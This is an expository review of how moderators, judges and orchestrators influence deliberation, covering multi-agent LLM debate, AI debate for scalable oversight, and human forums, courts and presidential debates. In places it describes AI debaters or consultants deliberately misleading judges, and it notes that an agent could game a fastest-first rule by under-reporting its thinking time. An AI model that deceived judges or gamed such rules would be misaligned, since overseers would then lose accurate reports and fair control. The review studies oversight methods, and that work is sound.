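A harsher measure is to take away a participant's next turn altogether. Zargari Marandi did this in the inflation debates, where a judge model silenced the lowest-ranked of three debaters in the second round. The study compared this with a version in which all three spoke in both rounds, and measured how much closer together their forecasts moved:

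agreement score = 1 − (variance of the forecasts in the last round ÷ variance in the first round)

A score of 1 means the forecasts ended up identical. The researcher set negative scores to 0, so a debate in which the forecasts moved apart counts the same as one in which the spread did not change.

The average score was 0.647 with silencing and 0.359 without it. Most of the difference probably comes from the silencing, because in both versions debaters in the second round read only first-round messages, so the judge's changes to the speaking order had little opportunity to affect what they wrote. In a third version, the models never read one another's messages and still scored 0.325, only slightly below ordinary debate without silencing. Some apparent agreement arises by accident, because chance movements can produce a positive score but never a negative one.

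Part of the gain from silencing may also come from leaving a forecast out of the score. Suppose three models forecast effects on inflation of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, and the judge silences the third. If the other two repeat their forecasts and the third no longer counts, the score is about 0.95, although no model has changed its forecast. Zargari Marandi does not say how the calculation treats the silenced model's forecast, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects persuasion.

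The models also engaged with one another less with silencing. They named another agent and took a position, for instance by agreeing or disagreeing, in 25.6% of turns, compared with 28.2% when all three spoke in both rounds and 32.0% when they could also read earlier messages from the same round. Only the difference between 25.6% and 32.0% was statistically significant. Silencing had no measurable effect on how varied the wording of the arguments was.

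The study was small, with 20 events, five runs of each, three debaters and two rounds. It did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so the models may have agreed on worse ones. The results also depend heavily on the judge, a model with seven billion parameters that could silence a debater with about 21 billion. Before the experiment, the researcher tested the judge on five pairs of comments, each with one about inflation and one that was plainly irrelevant, such as a remark about hiking and holiday photos. The judge preferred the relevant comment every time, but this test was much easier than deciding which of three serious forecasts to silence.

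Silencing is most dangerous when the lowest-ranked participant is a dissenter who is right. In the debate about the shaft key, a judge that made the same mistake as the weak models might have ranked the strong model last and taken away the turn it needed to persuade them.

### Matching the speaker to the purpose

Choosing who speaks next is a milder form of the same power, because every choice makes the others wait. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., 2026) tested it on hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent has a private clue. After every message, each agent reports how likely it considers each possible answer. The orchestrator uses these reports and the transcript to score the discussion, and lower scores are better. Uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and early confidence without new evidence raise the score, and new evidence lowers it.

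The orchestrator then picks a purpose for the next message and a speaker to suit it. To challenge the leading answer or clarify a disagreement, it calls on the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group average. To bring out new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is most likely to hold an unshared clue.

Before adding a message to the discussion, the orchestrator also generates a message for each possible purpose from the same point and compares their scores. If its first choice scores too far below the best one, it switches. The researchers use earlier discussions to set the permitted gap, so that the first choice stays within it with a probability they fix in advance. This guarantee applies only to the score at a single step, so the group's answer may still be wrong.

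Babu and colleagues isolated the effect of speaker choice by keeping the purpose of the message fixed and changing only who delivered it. They measured how much the score changed after one message and how far the chosen speaker fell short of the best one available, with 0 meaning the chosen speaker was the best.

| Who speaks next | Average change in score (lower is better) | Shortfall from the best speaker |
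|---|---|---|
| Agent matched to the purpose | −0.0079 | 0.4868 |
| Next agent in a fixed rotation | −0.0017 | 0.4839 |
| Random agent | +0.0145 | 0.4930 |
| Agent that disagrees most | +0.1205 | 0.5735 |
| Agent that has spoken most | +0.2815 | 0.7184 |

Picking the next speaker at random, or picking the most dissenting or most talkative agent, made the discussion worse on average. Matching the speaker to the purpose improved it. A fixed rotation also improved it, and came marginally closer than matching to the best available speaker. The researchers see only limited evidence that matching beats rotation, and they tested this on only one small model, Qwen3-8B.

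The most talkative agent probably did worst because it had already shared its clue and could do little but repeat itself. The result for the most dissenting agent is harder to interpret because the score treats disagreement and uncertainty as faults. A dissenter who makes the others doubt a wrong answer can worsen the score in the next step and still improve the final decision. A moderator that relied on such a score might learn to avoid the agents a mistaken group most needs to hear. The matched rule limits this risk by calling on dissenters when the goal is to challenge the group.

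Although these differences are small, the full system's best version got 83% of the tasks right across 12 models, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed rotation. But the 26% figure comes from earlier work that gave agents different instructions. The new system tells its agents to share relevant evidence and to say clearly if it rules out an option, and those instructions alone may explain much of the gain.

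In a further test that supports this reading, Babu and colleagues removed the step in which the orchestrator asks the least-heard agent for a short piece of evidence. Average accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 83.5%, so what the orchestrator asks for probably matters more than whom it asks. Hearing from quiet agents seems to matter most when the discussion can end early. Where a model could also end the discussion by calling a vote, removing the step lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, perhaps because the group then often voted before every agent had shared its clue.

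### The fastest agent or the most useful one

Other orchestrators let the agents compete to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* compares its fastest-first rule with a fixed rotation in simulated town-hall meetings about compulsory solar panels. At each step, every agent reports its private reaction and whether it wants to speak. Agents that reported more tension with what others had said were much more likely to want to speak, and those that saw speaking as socially risky were much less likely to.

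Which of the willing agents spoke depended mainly on the rule and little on these reactions. The odds that a willing agent got to speak were 3.3 times as high under the fastest-first rule as under rotation. This may be partly because agents with similar reactions asked to speak less often under the fastest-first rule, which left less competition. The study did not assess whether the discussions reached better conclusions.

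The rule is also easy to exploit, because each agent estimates its own thinking time and the orchestrator accepts the estimate without checking it. An agent trained to win arguments could learn to report a short time and speak repeatedly. Measuring the real time would prevent this but let small, quick models speak before larger ones, the order that lowered accuracy in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The interruption protocol has a similar bias if it gives the turn to whoever asks first when several listeners try to interrupt.

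Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to choose speakers by how much their answers are likely to improve the decision. The orchestrator keeps a probability for each possible answer and updates it after every message:

new belief in *h* ∝ old belief in *h* × *p*<sub>i</sub>(*z* | *h*)<sup>α<sub>i</sub></sup>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub>(*z* | *h*) is the probability that agent *i* would send message *z* if answer *h* were true. The orchestrator learns this probability from past tasks. The exponent α<sub>i</sub> reduces the weight of agents that are unreliable or tend to repeat what others have said. The orchestrator calls on another agent only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the cost of asking. In the paper's example, a group of agents looks for the cause of a computer outage, and the orchestrator can question the agent that reads the logs, run a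 diagnostic tool or hand the problem to a person.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the rule differs from the others. Suppose the orchestrator must choose between A and B and considers A 70% likely. One agent is right 65% of the time and answers at once, while another is right 85% of the time but is slow. If the fast agent says B, A is still 56% likely, so the orchestrator would still choose A. The fast agent's answer therefore cannot change the decision, even though the fastest-first rule would let it speak first. If the slow agent says B, the probability of A drops to 29% and the orchestrator switches to B. Asking the slow agent raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 85%, so the orchestrator should ask it unless the harm from the delay outweighs that gain.

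Valuing one answer at a time, however, can make an orchestrator miss useful consultations. Suppose two independent agents are each right 65% of the time. Neither agent's answer can change the decision alone, but if both say B, B becomes about 60% likely. Consulting both would raise the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 74%, but an orchestrator that looks only one question ahead would consult neither. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest such one-step estimates to keep the system fast, and they list calculating further ahead as an unsolved problem.

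The researchers propose the rule but do not test it in an experiment. Much would depend on how the orchestrator rates each agent. If it wrongly rates an agent as unreliable, it stops asking that agent and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The researchers therefore recommend that orchestrators balance relying on agents with a good record against trying out the others. A fixed rotation does this automatically but wastes some turns.

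## Does it matter who chooses the questions?

Whoever asks the questions in a debate can decide what it is about and which side has to prove its point. But in the most direct test with AI debaters, judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who only read. Questions seem to help more when an orchestrator asks them of models that can change their answers. In court, the side that is asked more questions loses more often, probably in large part because judges press the side they already doubt.

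### One debate, two questions

Suppose two AI debaters argue before a judge about whether a city should turn a car lane into a bus lane. Both have read the report on a month-long trial, in which bus journeys became six minutes shorter and some shops complained of late deliveries. Nobody measured the shops' sales. The moderator has time for one question.

In one version, the moderator asks the opponent of the lane why passengers should give up those six minutes. The opponent spends its turn arguing that the trial took place in August, when traffic is light. The supporter has no question to answer, so it adds that 9,000 people a day use the route. In the other version, the moderator asks the supporter how it knows that the shops will not lose customers. The supporter has to admit that nobody measured sales. The opponent then uses its free turn to describe a baker whose flour arrived after opening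 time. A judge could reasonably favour the lane after the first version and reject it after the second, though the debaters had the same facts and the moderator argued for neither side.

With each question, the moderator picked the issue and used up one side's turn. The question about the shops also shifted the burden of proof. If the moderator had instead asked the opponent for evidence that shops had lost customers, the missing sales figures would have counted against the opponent. The debaters could also tell from both questions what the moderator was thinking about, so in a longer debate they would probably have kept returning to it.

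Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect case illustrates how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose three aspects favour Ann and two favour Ben, and a moderator picks two to discuss. If the moderator picks Ben's two, the listener hears nothing in Ann's favour. A listener who thought the moderator had picked at random would then put Ben's chance of a majority at 87.5%, because Ann could have one only if all three remaining aspects favoured her. The listener also can't learn from which arguments the debaters choose to make, because an answer to a set question shows nothing about the other aspects.

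### Judges who could ask

The human experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave judges more control than most later ones. Debaters, many of them from a university debating team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. They could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. On each of its turns, the judge could ask questions, tell a debater what it still had to prove, and state a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to stop, and earned the score

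log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer scored −1, and one who was rightly certain scored 0, so each extra round cost a twentieth of that range.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the researchers gave three reasons why they succeeded where an earlier experiment had failed: the judges' questions, longer debates than in that experiment, and a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judge. But every judge could ask questions, so the experiment can't show what the questions contributed.

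The study does show that judges sometimes misused their power to end a debate. They got about two dozen debates wrong. A quarter of these ended after a single round, and another 8% ended just after the judge had switched sides. In those cases, neither debater could answer the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers suggest requiring one more round after the first and after any switch.

Showing debaters the judge's probability may also help both sides, since the honest debater can see which point is still unclear and the dishonest one can see which mistaken hunch to encourage. Dishonest debaters played to a false intuition of the judge's in 29% of the debates that went wrong, although some would surely have done so without seeing the probabilities.

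Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the effect of the judge's questions separately. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated the same kind of stories over three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. Interactive human judges could comment after each round, while static judges could not. Debate helped people reach about 88% accuracy, and the two groups of judges were equally accurate. The researchers found this surprising, because an interactive judge can direct the debaters to the points the judge is most unsure about.

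Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo question the debaters on 400 problems, then gave the transcripts to several language models to judge. Every judge was less accurate than with static debates, which had no questions. These models are old, and a current one might well ask better questions.

### Why the questions added so little

A judge who has not read the story does not know what the debaters are leaving out. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. The judge could ask for better evidence but could not say which passage to look for.

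Questions also had little room to improve the result. People who had read the stories scored about 89% on a similar set of problems, only slightly more than the judges, though the researchers expected the highest achievable score to be higher for the problems they used. The word limit may also have mattered. A debater that uses 60 of its 150 words to answer a judge's question has only 90 left for its own case, so a poor question can take space from a better argument.

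The most important reason is probably that each debater already had an opponent looking for its weak points. In a consultancy, only the judge's questions challenge the expert. In 52% of the mistaken human consultancies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of questioning made model judges more accurate in consultancy, but extra rounds of debate did not.

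Even so, a judge's questions don't make up for the lack of an opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let model judges question a consultant but only read debates. The judges still reached better verdicts with debate on all the tasks, which ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics and images.

Two newer experiments with human judges had consistent results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges could question either debater after each of three rounds or, in the consultancy condition, the single consultant. Carro and colleagues let judges question a consultant but not debaters.

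| Experiment | Format | Could the judge ask questions? | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | Yes | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | Yes | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | No | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | Yes | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate when they heard two sides, but not when they could only question one side. We can learn little about the value of questions from the difference between the two debate rows, because the topics and the judges' starting beliefs also differed. Neither experiment compared interactive with static judges of the same human debates, so Khan and colleagues' 2024 result remains the best evidence on that comparison.

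The consultancies that Rahman and colleagues ran also show that asking questions can do little to protect a judge from being misled. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. After three rounds in which the judge could challenge the consultant, the judge still had the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions.

### Questions to models that can change their answers

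*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) tested questions in a setting where no model has a side to defend. Models called solvers each propose an answer to a puzzle that combines text and pictures. Other models, called reflectors, mark each answer as right, wrong or uncertain and explain why. The orchestrator then summarises this feedback for each solver and adds "challenge questions" that make the solver look again at particular parts of the picture or text. The debate ends when all the solvers agree and all the reflectors approve, or after eight rounds.

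To measure the value of the questions, the researchers ran the system again with an orchestrator that only summarised. They also replaced the usual orchestrator, GPT-4o, with Phi-4, a much weaker model that can't read images. The models in each team served as both solvers and reflectors.

| Team | Orchestrator | With questions | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 62.1% |
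| GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-4 | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-4 | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Questions raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.0 points, while using the weaker orchestrator lowered it by at most one point as long as that orchestrator asked questions. The choice of orchestrator probably mattered little because the orchestrator needed no insight of its own. Like the weaker orchestrator, GPT-4o did not see the pictures in this role, so both had to build their questions from errors the reflectors had found. A moderator with good information from others may not have to be very capable itself.

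But the evidence is thin. Cherian and colleagues ran this comparison only on the puzzles for the youngest children, one of six age groups in a set of 840, so a difference of three points is about four puzzles. The four comparisons also use the same puzzles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. And a solver may benefit from any request to look again, so a fairer test would compare the questions with a standard instruction to check the answer. Babu and colleagues' work on hidden-profile tasks is consistent with this result, though, since their groups did somewhat worse when the orchestrator stopped asking quiet agents for evidence.

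Questions are likely to help solvers more than advocates. A solver that notices a mistake can correct it in the group's answer, but an advocate has to defend its assigned position even after noticing a mistake in it. A question may then only produce a better excuse, and the judge has to infer the mistake from that reply. The questioner's knowledge matters too. The orchestrator in *WISE* passed on specific objections from models that had checked the answer, whereas the judges in Khan and colleagues' study knew less about the story than the debaters they questioned.

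Solvers can also react too strongly to a question and give up a correct answer. Suppose a solver gets 60 out of 100 problems right, and questioning leads it to fix 20% of its wrong answers and abandon 5% of its right ones. It gains eight correct answers and loses three. If it had started with 90 right, it would gain two and lose four or five. The better the solvers are, the more carefully an orchestrator has to choose which answers to question. *WISE* provides some protection by ending the debate once every reflector approves, but a reflector that wrongly rejects a good answer can still trigger a harmful question.

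### Questions to presidential candidates

Moderators of US presidential debates have great freedom in choosing questions. Jim Lehrer, who moderated twelve, said that the moderator alone decides on the subjects, the questions and when to move on. *The Press as Politicos* (Teten, 2017), which quotes Lehrer, examines how moderators used this freedom in the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. It sorts their questions into neutral policy questions and "personal attack" questions. The attack category includes questions that set candidates against each other, describe a candidate's policy unfavourably before asking about it, or leave no good way to answer.

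| Share of attack questions | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election debates | under 30% | 36% | almost 60% |
| Republican primary debates | 27% | 51% | almost 60% |
| Democratic primary debates | 32% | no debates | almost 54% |

The choice of host affected the share of attack questions. CNN and Fox News ran nine of the ten primary debates with the highest shares, although they hosted only about two in five of the primary debates in the study. The share also varied widely within each network, ranging from 26.5% to 80% on CNN. Teten found no strong sign that moderators attacked one party's candidates more than the other's.

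An attack question shifts the burden of proof and uses up the candidate's time, as the question about the shops did. Teten argues that candidates often had to spend their whole answer defending themselves. But the category is broad enough to include a request that Mitt Romney show how he arrived at his claim of creating over 100,000 jobs, which a judge in an AI debate would consider a reasonable demand for evidence. It also includes questions that repeated what candidates had said about one another. In 2016, for example, Wolf Blitzer asked Bernie Sanders whether Hillary Clinton had the judgment to be president, after Sanders had questioned it himself. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a nastier campaign. The study did not measure whether the questions changed anyone's vote.

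Moderators also decide who gets the questions. *Media Bias Alert*, from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, compared candidates' poll standing with their share of questions in the Democratic debates of July 2019. The two matched only loosely on one night, when Elizabeth Warren got more questions than Bernie Sanders, who polled higher, and Pete Buttigieg got about as many as Beto O'Rourke despite having nearly twice his support. On the other night, Joe Biden had 30% in the polls and almost 24% of the questions, and Kamala Harris came second in both. Andrew Yang ranked seventh in the polls but got the second-lowest number of questions of all 20 candidates.

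A low share of the questions may have hurt Yang, but these figures can't show that it did. As with speaking time, it is at least as plausible that popularity affects how many questions a candidate gets as the reverse. Questions also don't always help the candidate who gets them. Even a hostile question brings attention to a little-known candidate, while a front-runner may prefer not to be asked.

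### Questions in court

In the US Supreme Court, a side is less likely to win when the justices ask it more questions than its opponent. John Roberts counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the losing side had received more in 24. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, tested his observation on 2,952 cases from 1979 to 2007. The petitioner, the side that wants the Court to overturn a lower court's ruling, won 62% of all cases. It won 71% when it got fewer questions than the other side and 53% when it got more.

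The pattern is real but weaker than Roberts's small sample suggested. Judging by the percentages, the petitioner got fewer questions in about half the cases. Someone who always predicted a loss for the side that got more questions would therefore have been right about 59% of the time, slightly less often than someone who always predicted a win for the petitioner.

Epstein and colleagues discuss several explanations. A lawyer with a weak case gives unsatisfactory answers, which lead to further questions. A justice who leans against one side after reading the written arguments may also question that side more to test whether its case is as weak as it seems. In both situations, the case is weak before the questions reveal it, although a very good answer could still change the justice's mind.

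The remaining explanation is that justices who have made up their minds may use questions to persuade undecided colleagues, by exposing flaws in one side's case or keeping its lawyer from making the best arguments. The hearing is a good opportunity because the justices rarely discuss a case with one another beforehand. Afterwards they state their views in order of seniority, often with little discussion, so a junior justice who waits until then may speak only after a senior colleague has taken a position. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), by the same researchers, adds that a justice can ridicule a lawyer's argument but could not politely do the same to a colleague who made it.

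Lost time probably explains little of the pattern. On average, the justices' questions to the losing side contained 159 to 185 more words than their questions to the winning side. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is just over one of the thirty minutes each side usually has. Persuasion is harder to rule out. Epstein and colleagues did not expect their data to decide between the explanations, and the justices may well do all of these things.

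*A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) uses nearly 1,400 cases to build models that predict each justice's vote from the timing, tone and wording of that justice's questions, as well as their number. It also cites an earlier finding that a side's chance of winning rises by about 20% when the justices use more unpleasant language towards its opponent. Even perfect predictions would not show that the questions influenced the votes, because the justices could all have decided in advance and then questioned the losing side out of habit.

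The same distinction matters for AI judges. If a model judging alone asks one side more questions, this may only reveal which way it is leaning, since it has no colleagues to persuade. On a panel whose members read one another's questions, the first judge's doubts could spread to the rest. Khan and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they trained a model judge on transcripts from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They deleted the human judge's final comment from each transcript because it often stated which answer the judge was leaning towards, and the model could have learned to copy that instead of weighing the arguments.

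## How far can a moderator with a preference move a group?

A moderator who openly backs one option can win over a noticeable minority of a group. In one experiment with students, moderators who argued for an option shifted votes by 14 to 20.5 percentage points. In a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, groups' answers depended strongly on which moderator they had. But in Tanzania, trained moderators who kept their views to themselves had no detectable effect on participants' opinions. Most of this evidence mixes what moderators said with how they ran the discussion, so we can learn little from it about the effect of procedure alone.

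### A national forum with moderators assigned by lot

In 2004, the government of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the western coast of Africa, held a national forum on the country's economic priorities. Citizens met at 56 sites in 148 groups of about 15 to 20 people. Each group worked through the same list of questions with a moderator picked at random from a pool of public officials and civil-society leaders. Many moderators led several groups.

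Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this lottery to measure how much a group's answers depended on its moderator. In many cases, the moderator's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in answers. Because moderators were assigned at random, only luck could have matched them with like-minded groups. Groups at the same site might still resemble one another, so the researchers repeated the test controlling for location. The differences between moderators were still statistically significant on nine of twelve questions at the 10% level and on seven at the 5% level. By chance alone, one would expect about one significant result at the 10% level and fewer than one at the 5% level.

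### What a third of the variation means

It's tempting to read the result as saying that moderators decided a third of the answers. Humphreys and colleagues use a simple model to explain the actual connection. Suppose a group left to itself would choose option 1 with probability *q*. A share α of moderators prefer option 1 and the rest prefer option 2. When a moderator dislikes the group's choice, the moderator manages to reverse it with probability β. It follows that a share *p* = αβ + *q*(1 − β) of all groups choose option 1, and that the share of variation explained by moderators is

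*R*² = α(1 − α)β² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If moderators and groups are both evenly split between the options, this reduces to *R*² = β². An *R*² of one third then means that moderators could reverse a choice they disliked about 58% of the time. They would already agree with half of the choices, so they would change the outcome in about 29% of groups. The researchers show that β is never smaller than *R*², so the share of variation explained is a lower bound on how often moderators could reverse a choice they disliked.

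The bound can be far below the moderators' actual influence. If every moderator preferred option 1 and always got the group to choose it, there would be no variation to explain, and *R*² would be zero even though the moderators decided every outcome. The method detects only differences between moderators, so it misses any influence they have in common. Measuring that common influence would have required groups without a moderator, and the forum had none.

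Chance, on the other hand, can make the moderators' effect look larger than it was. The study had between thirty and forty moderators for 148 groups, or about four groups each, and the average of four groups would differ from the overall average even if moderators had no effect. Such moderators would still appear to account for 20% to 27% of the variation on average. If the reported third is a raw share, the standard correction for chance would cut it to between 9% and 17%. The significance tests already allow for chance, so moderators almost certainly made a difference, but perhaps a smaller one than the reported third suggests.

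### Persuasion, silence or a slanted record

A share of variation also doesn't show how the moderators influenced the answers. They may have persuaded people, or participants may have kept quiet about views they thought the moderator would dislike. The moderators also reported their groups' conclusions, and could have slanted those reports towards their own opinions even if they hadn't affected the discussion.

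The researchers had surveyed individuals before and after the forum, so they could look for persuasion. Average opinions changed significantly on only one question, the preferred tax rate, where the mean fell from 16% to 11% but the median stayed at 10%. This is some evidence against mass persuasion, but the effects of moderators who pushed in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the averages. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not tell self-censorship from misreporting, and suggest that a future experiment have one person moderate and another report.

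They also checked whether groups tended to give the answers their moderators preferred. This evidence has a serious weakness, because the moderators stated their preferences about a week after the meetings. Imai and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, point out that a moderator who had failed to sway a group might claim to have preferred its answer to look effective, or might have come to agree with it. They show that ignoring this problem can considerably overestimate the moderators' influence. Without further assumptions, the data are always compatible with the moderators' preferences having no effect.

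Humphreys and colleagues anticipated the objection that moderators may have copied their stated preferences from their groups. On some questions, who moderated affected the groups' answers and moderators' stated preferences matched those answers, while on others neither was true. For copying to explain this pattern, moderators would have had to sway their groups through something other than their opinions and then adopt the opinion the group reached. The researchers call this explanation convoluted but admit that they cannot yet rule it out. The objection does not affect the finding that moderators' identity mattered, because that finding does not depend on their stated preferences.

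A moderator's identity includes more than opinions, though. Answers differed by the moderator's gender on two questions and by the moderator's age on another two. Imai and Yamamoto add that better-educated moderators might have different spending priorities and also be more persuasive. The lottery assigned moderators to groups, but it could not assign their preferences separately from their other traits.

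### An endorsement with an argument

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, solved that problem by writing the moderators' opinions for them. Their participants were 107 students in a politics course at Yale University, who did not know they were in an experiment. The students were to decide what work the course would require, in a secret majority vote that was binding on the whole class. Before voting, they discussed the options for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six.

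The first question was whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. Each group's moderator was a graduate student who was randomly assigned to stay neutral, argue for the short papers or argue for the long one. Moderators who took a side read out an argument at the start, another halfway through and a third just before the vote. They could also nod or shake their heads while students spoke.

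| Moderator's script | Students | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for the long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 (19.5%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| For three short papers | 34 | 4 (11.8%) | 1 (2.9%) |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 12 (37.5%) |

Compared with neutral moderators, those who argued for the short papers raised support for them by 14 points, and those who argued for the long paper raised its support by 20.5 points. Since 83% of students in the neutral groups chose the short papers, the first gain was most of the 17 points possible, while the second was about a quarter of the 83 points possible.

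Part of the 14-point difference existed before anyone spoke, because the groups that heard arguments for the short papers happened to contain fewer supporters of the long one. When Spada and Vreeland controlled for students' earlier preferences, the effect in favour of the short papers fell to 7 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance. The effect in favour of the long paper rose slightly, to 23 points.

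On the second question, 94% of students with a neutral moderator voted for a midterm plus a final exam covering only part of the course. Moderators who argued for a single final exam on the whole course reduced this to 74%, although more than a third of the students they swayed said they were indifferent rather than choosing the single exam. Moderators who argued for the popular option had few votes left to gain and produced no measurable change.

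The estimates are less certain than the researchers' intervals imply. For the first question, the two 95% intervals run from just above zero to 28 and 41 points respectively. These calculations treat the 107 votes as independent. Spada and Vreeland justify this by noting that students were assigned to groups at random, but the members of each group then talked for 15 minutes and heard the same moderator. One forceful student could have moved several votes. With only seven to nine groups for each script, a calculation that allowed for this would probably give wider intervals, and those for the first question might include zero.

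Moderators did not overturn a majority on either question. Even where they argued for the long paper, 62.5% of students voted for the short ones. A 20-point shift would decide a vote that started at 55 to 45, but opinion in this class was too lopsided for a shift of that size to change the outcome.

It's also unclear how much of the shift was undue influence. One script reminded students that they could use the short paper as a draft for the long one, so they would need only one set of ideas. The professor had already told the class this, but a student who had overlooked it could reasonably change sides on hearing it. Every moderator who took a side also gave arguments for it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of who made them.

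The moderators with a side had no extra control over the discussion. They had to follow a script, which did not allow them to skip a student, cut one off or choose the next question. Several said afterwards that it had left them feeling paralysed. Their influence came from advocacy, so the 20.5 points do not measure the power of a moderator who controls turns. Moderators outside the laboratory often use both advocacy and control over turns. Spada attended meetings of the council that helps set the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where he saw moderators interrupt people, shout, manipulate the agenda and warn that critics of the city government would lose funding for their projects.

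### No sign of influence in Tanzania

Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas off its coast in 2010. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, brought 370 people from across the country to Dar es Salaam in 2015 to discuss for two days what to do with the revenue. They knew of the São Tomé result and designed the event to avoid repeating it. Moderators were trained and supervised, and were told to encourage everyone to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves. Participants met in 25 groups of about 15, each with a randomly assigned moderator, and questioned experts between sessions. The groups took no vote and sought no consensus. Weeks later, interviewers asked people for their views privately by telephone.

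The participants were open to persuasion. Compared with similar people outside the programme, their support for exporting the gas rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and their support for paying out the revenue in cash fell by 0.29. A second group only watched a video about the options, and their opinions did not change measurably.

The moderators' own views, recorded beforehand this time, predicted almost none of this. When a moderator was one unit more favourable to a policy, participants ended up 0.023 units more favourable, with a standard error of 0.026. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, and its upper end is about a quarter of the shift that attending the event produced. The published version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022), also reports no evidence that moderators or fellow group members swayed the results.

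This is good evidence that the moderators did not pull people towards their own opinions, but weaker evidence that they had no influence at all. Each moderator led only one session per topic, so Sandefur and colleagues could not compare several groups under the same moderator, as the São Tomé study did. They found, however, that differences between groups were not statistically significant overall, which counts against any strong influence that varied between moderators, whether through opinions, tone or the handling of turns.

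As in São Tomé, comparing moderators would miss any influence that all the groups shared, such as a lean against cash payments in the briefing material, the experts' answers or the moderators' training. Participants did move against cash payments, towards the view of Tanzania's policy elite. That may be because the arguments against cash payments are better, but comparing moderators can't show whether that is the reason.

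The researchers also tested whether reports of the discussions were slanted. They asked moderators and independent note-takers to summarise each discussion, then compared the summaries with participants' private answers, which they matched closely. Sandefur and colleagues report no relationship between the summaries and the moderators' own views, but one of their two estimates is clearly negative, at −0.35 with a standard error of 0.11. The paper's labels are inconsistent about whether this estimate is for the moderators' summaries or the note-takers', but in either case the summaries leaned away from the moderator's views. Moderators who try hard to be neutral may overcompensate, for instance by giving the other side a more generous hearing.

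One of the researchers, James Fishkin, developed the format used in Tanzania and holds its trademark, so he had an interest in a good result. But the team registered the main measures of opinion in advance and has made the data public.

### Why the results differ

| | São Tomé | Yale | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | Officials and civil-society leaders | Graduate students | Trained facilitators |
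| Their opinions | Their own | Scripted, or none expressed | Their own, kept private |
| What researchers measured | The answer reported for the group | Secret ballots straight afterwards | Private interviews weeks later |
| Result | Over a third of the variation in many cases | Shifts of up to 20.5 points | No detectable effect |

Much of the contrast between the two African events is probably due to the kind of answer each collected. In São Tomé, each group had to produce one answer, which its moderator reported. A participant who disagreed could be outvoted, stay silent or be left out of the record. In Tanzania, each person answered alone, so nothing a moderator wrote down could alter the main results. If the researchers had measured only private opinions in São Tomé, they might have found much less moderator influence.

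The Yale result shows that private answers don't fully protect a group from a moderator's influence, because moderators still moved students who voted in secret. But those students voted moments after hearing the moderator's last argument. The Tanzanian moderators made no arguments, and their participants had weeks in which any passing impression could fade.

Sandefur and colleagues emphasise training and private answers as explanations. Training may well have helped, but the stakes also differed. Moderators in São Tomé were officials and activists who could expect the forum to influence spending in their own fields. In Tanzania the result was an opinion poll, so a moderator gained little by biasing it. A trained moderator with a strong interest in the outcome might behave more like those in Porto Alegre. No study has varied training, stakes and the form of the answer separately, so it is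 unknown how much each contributes.

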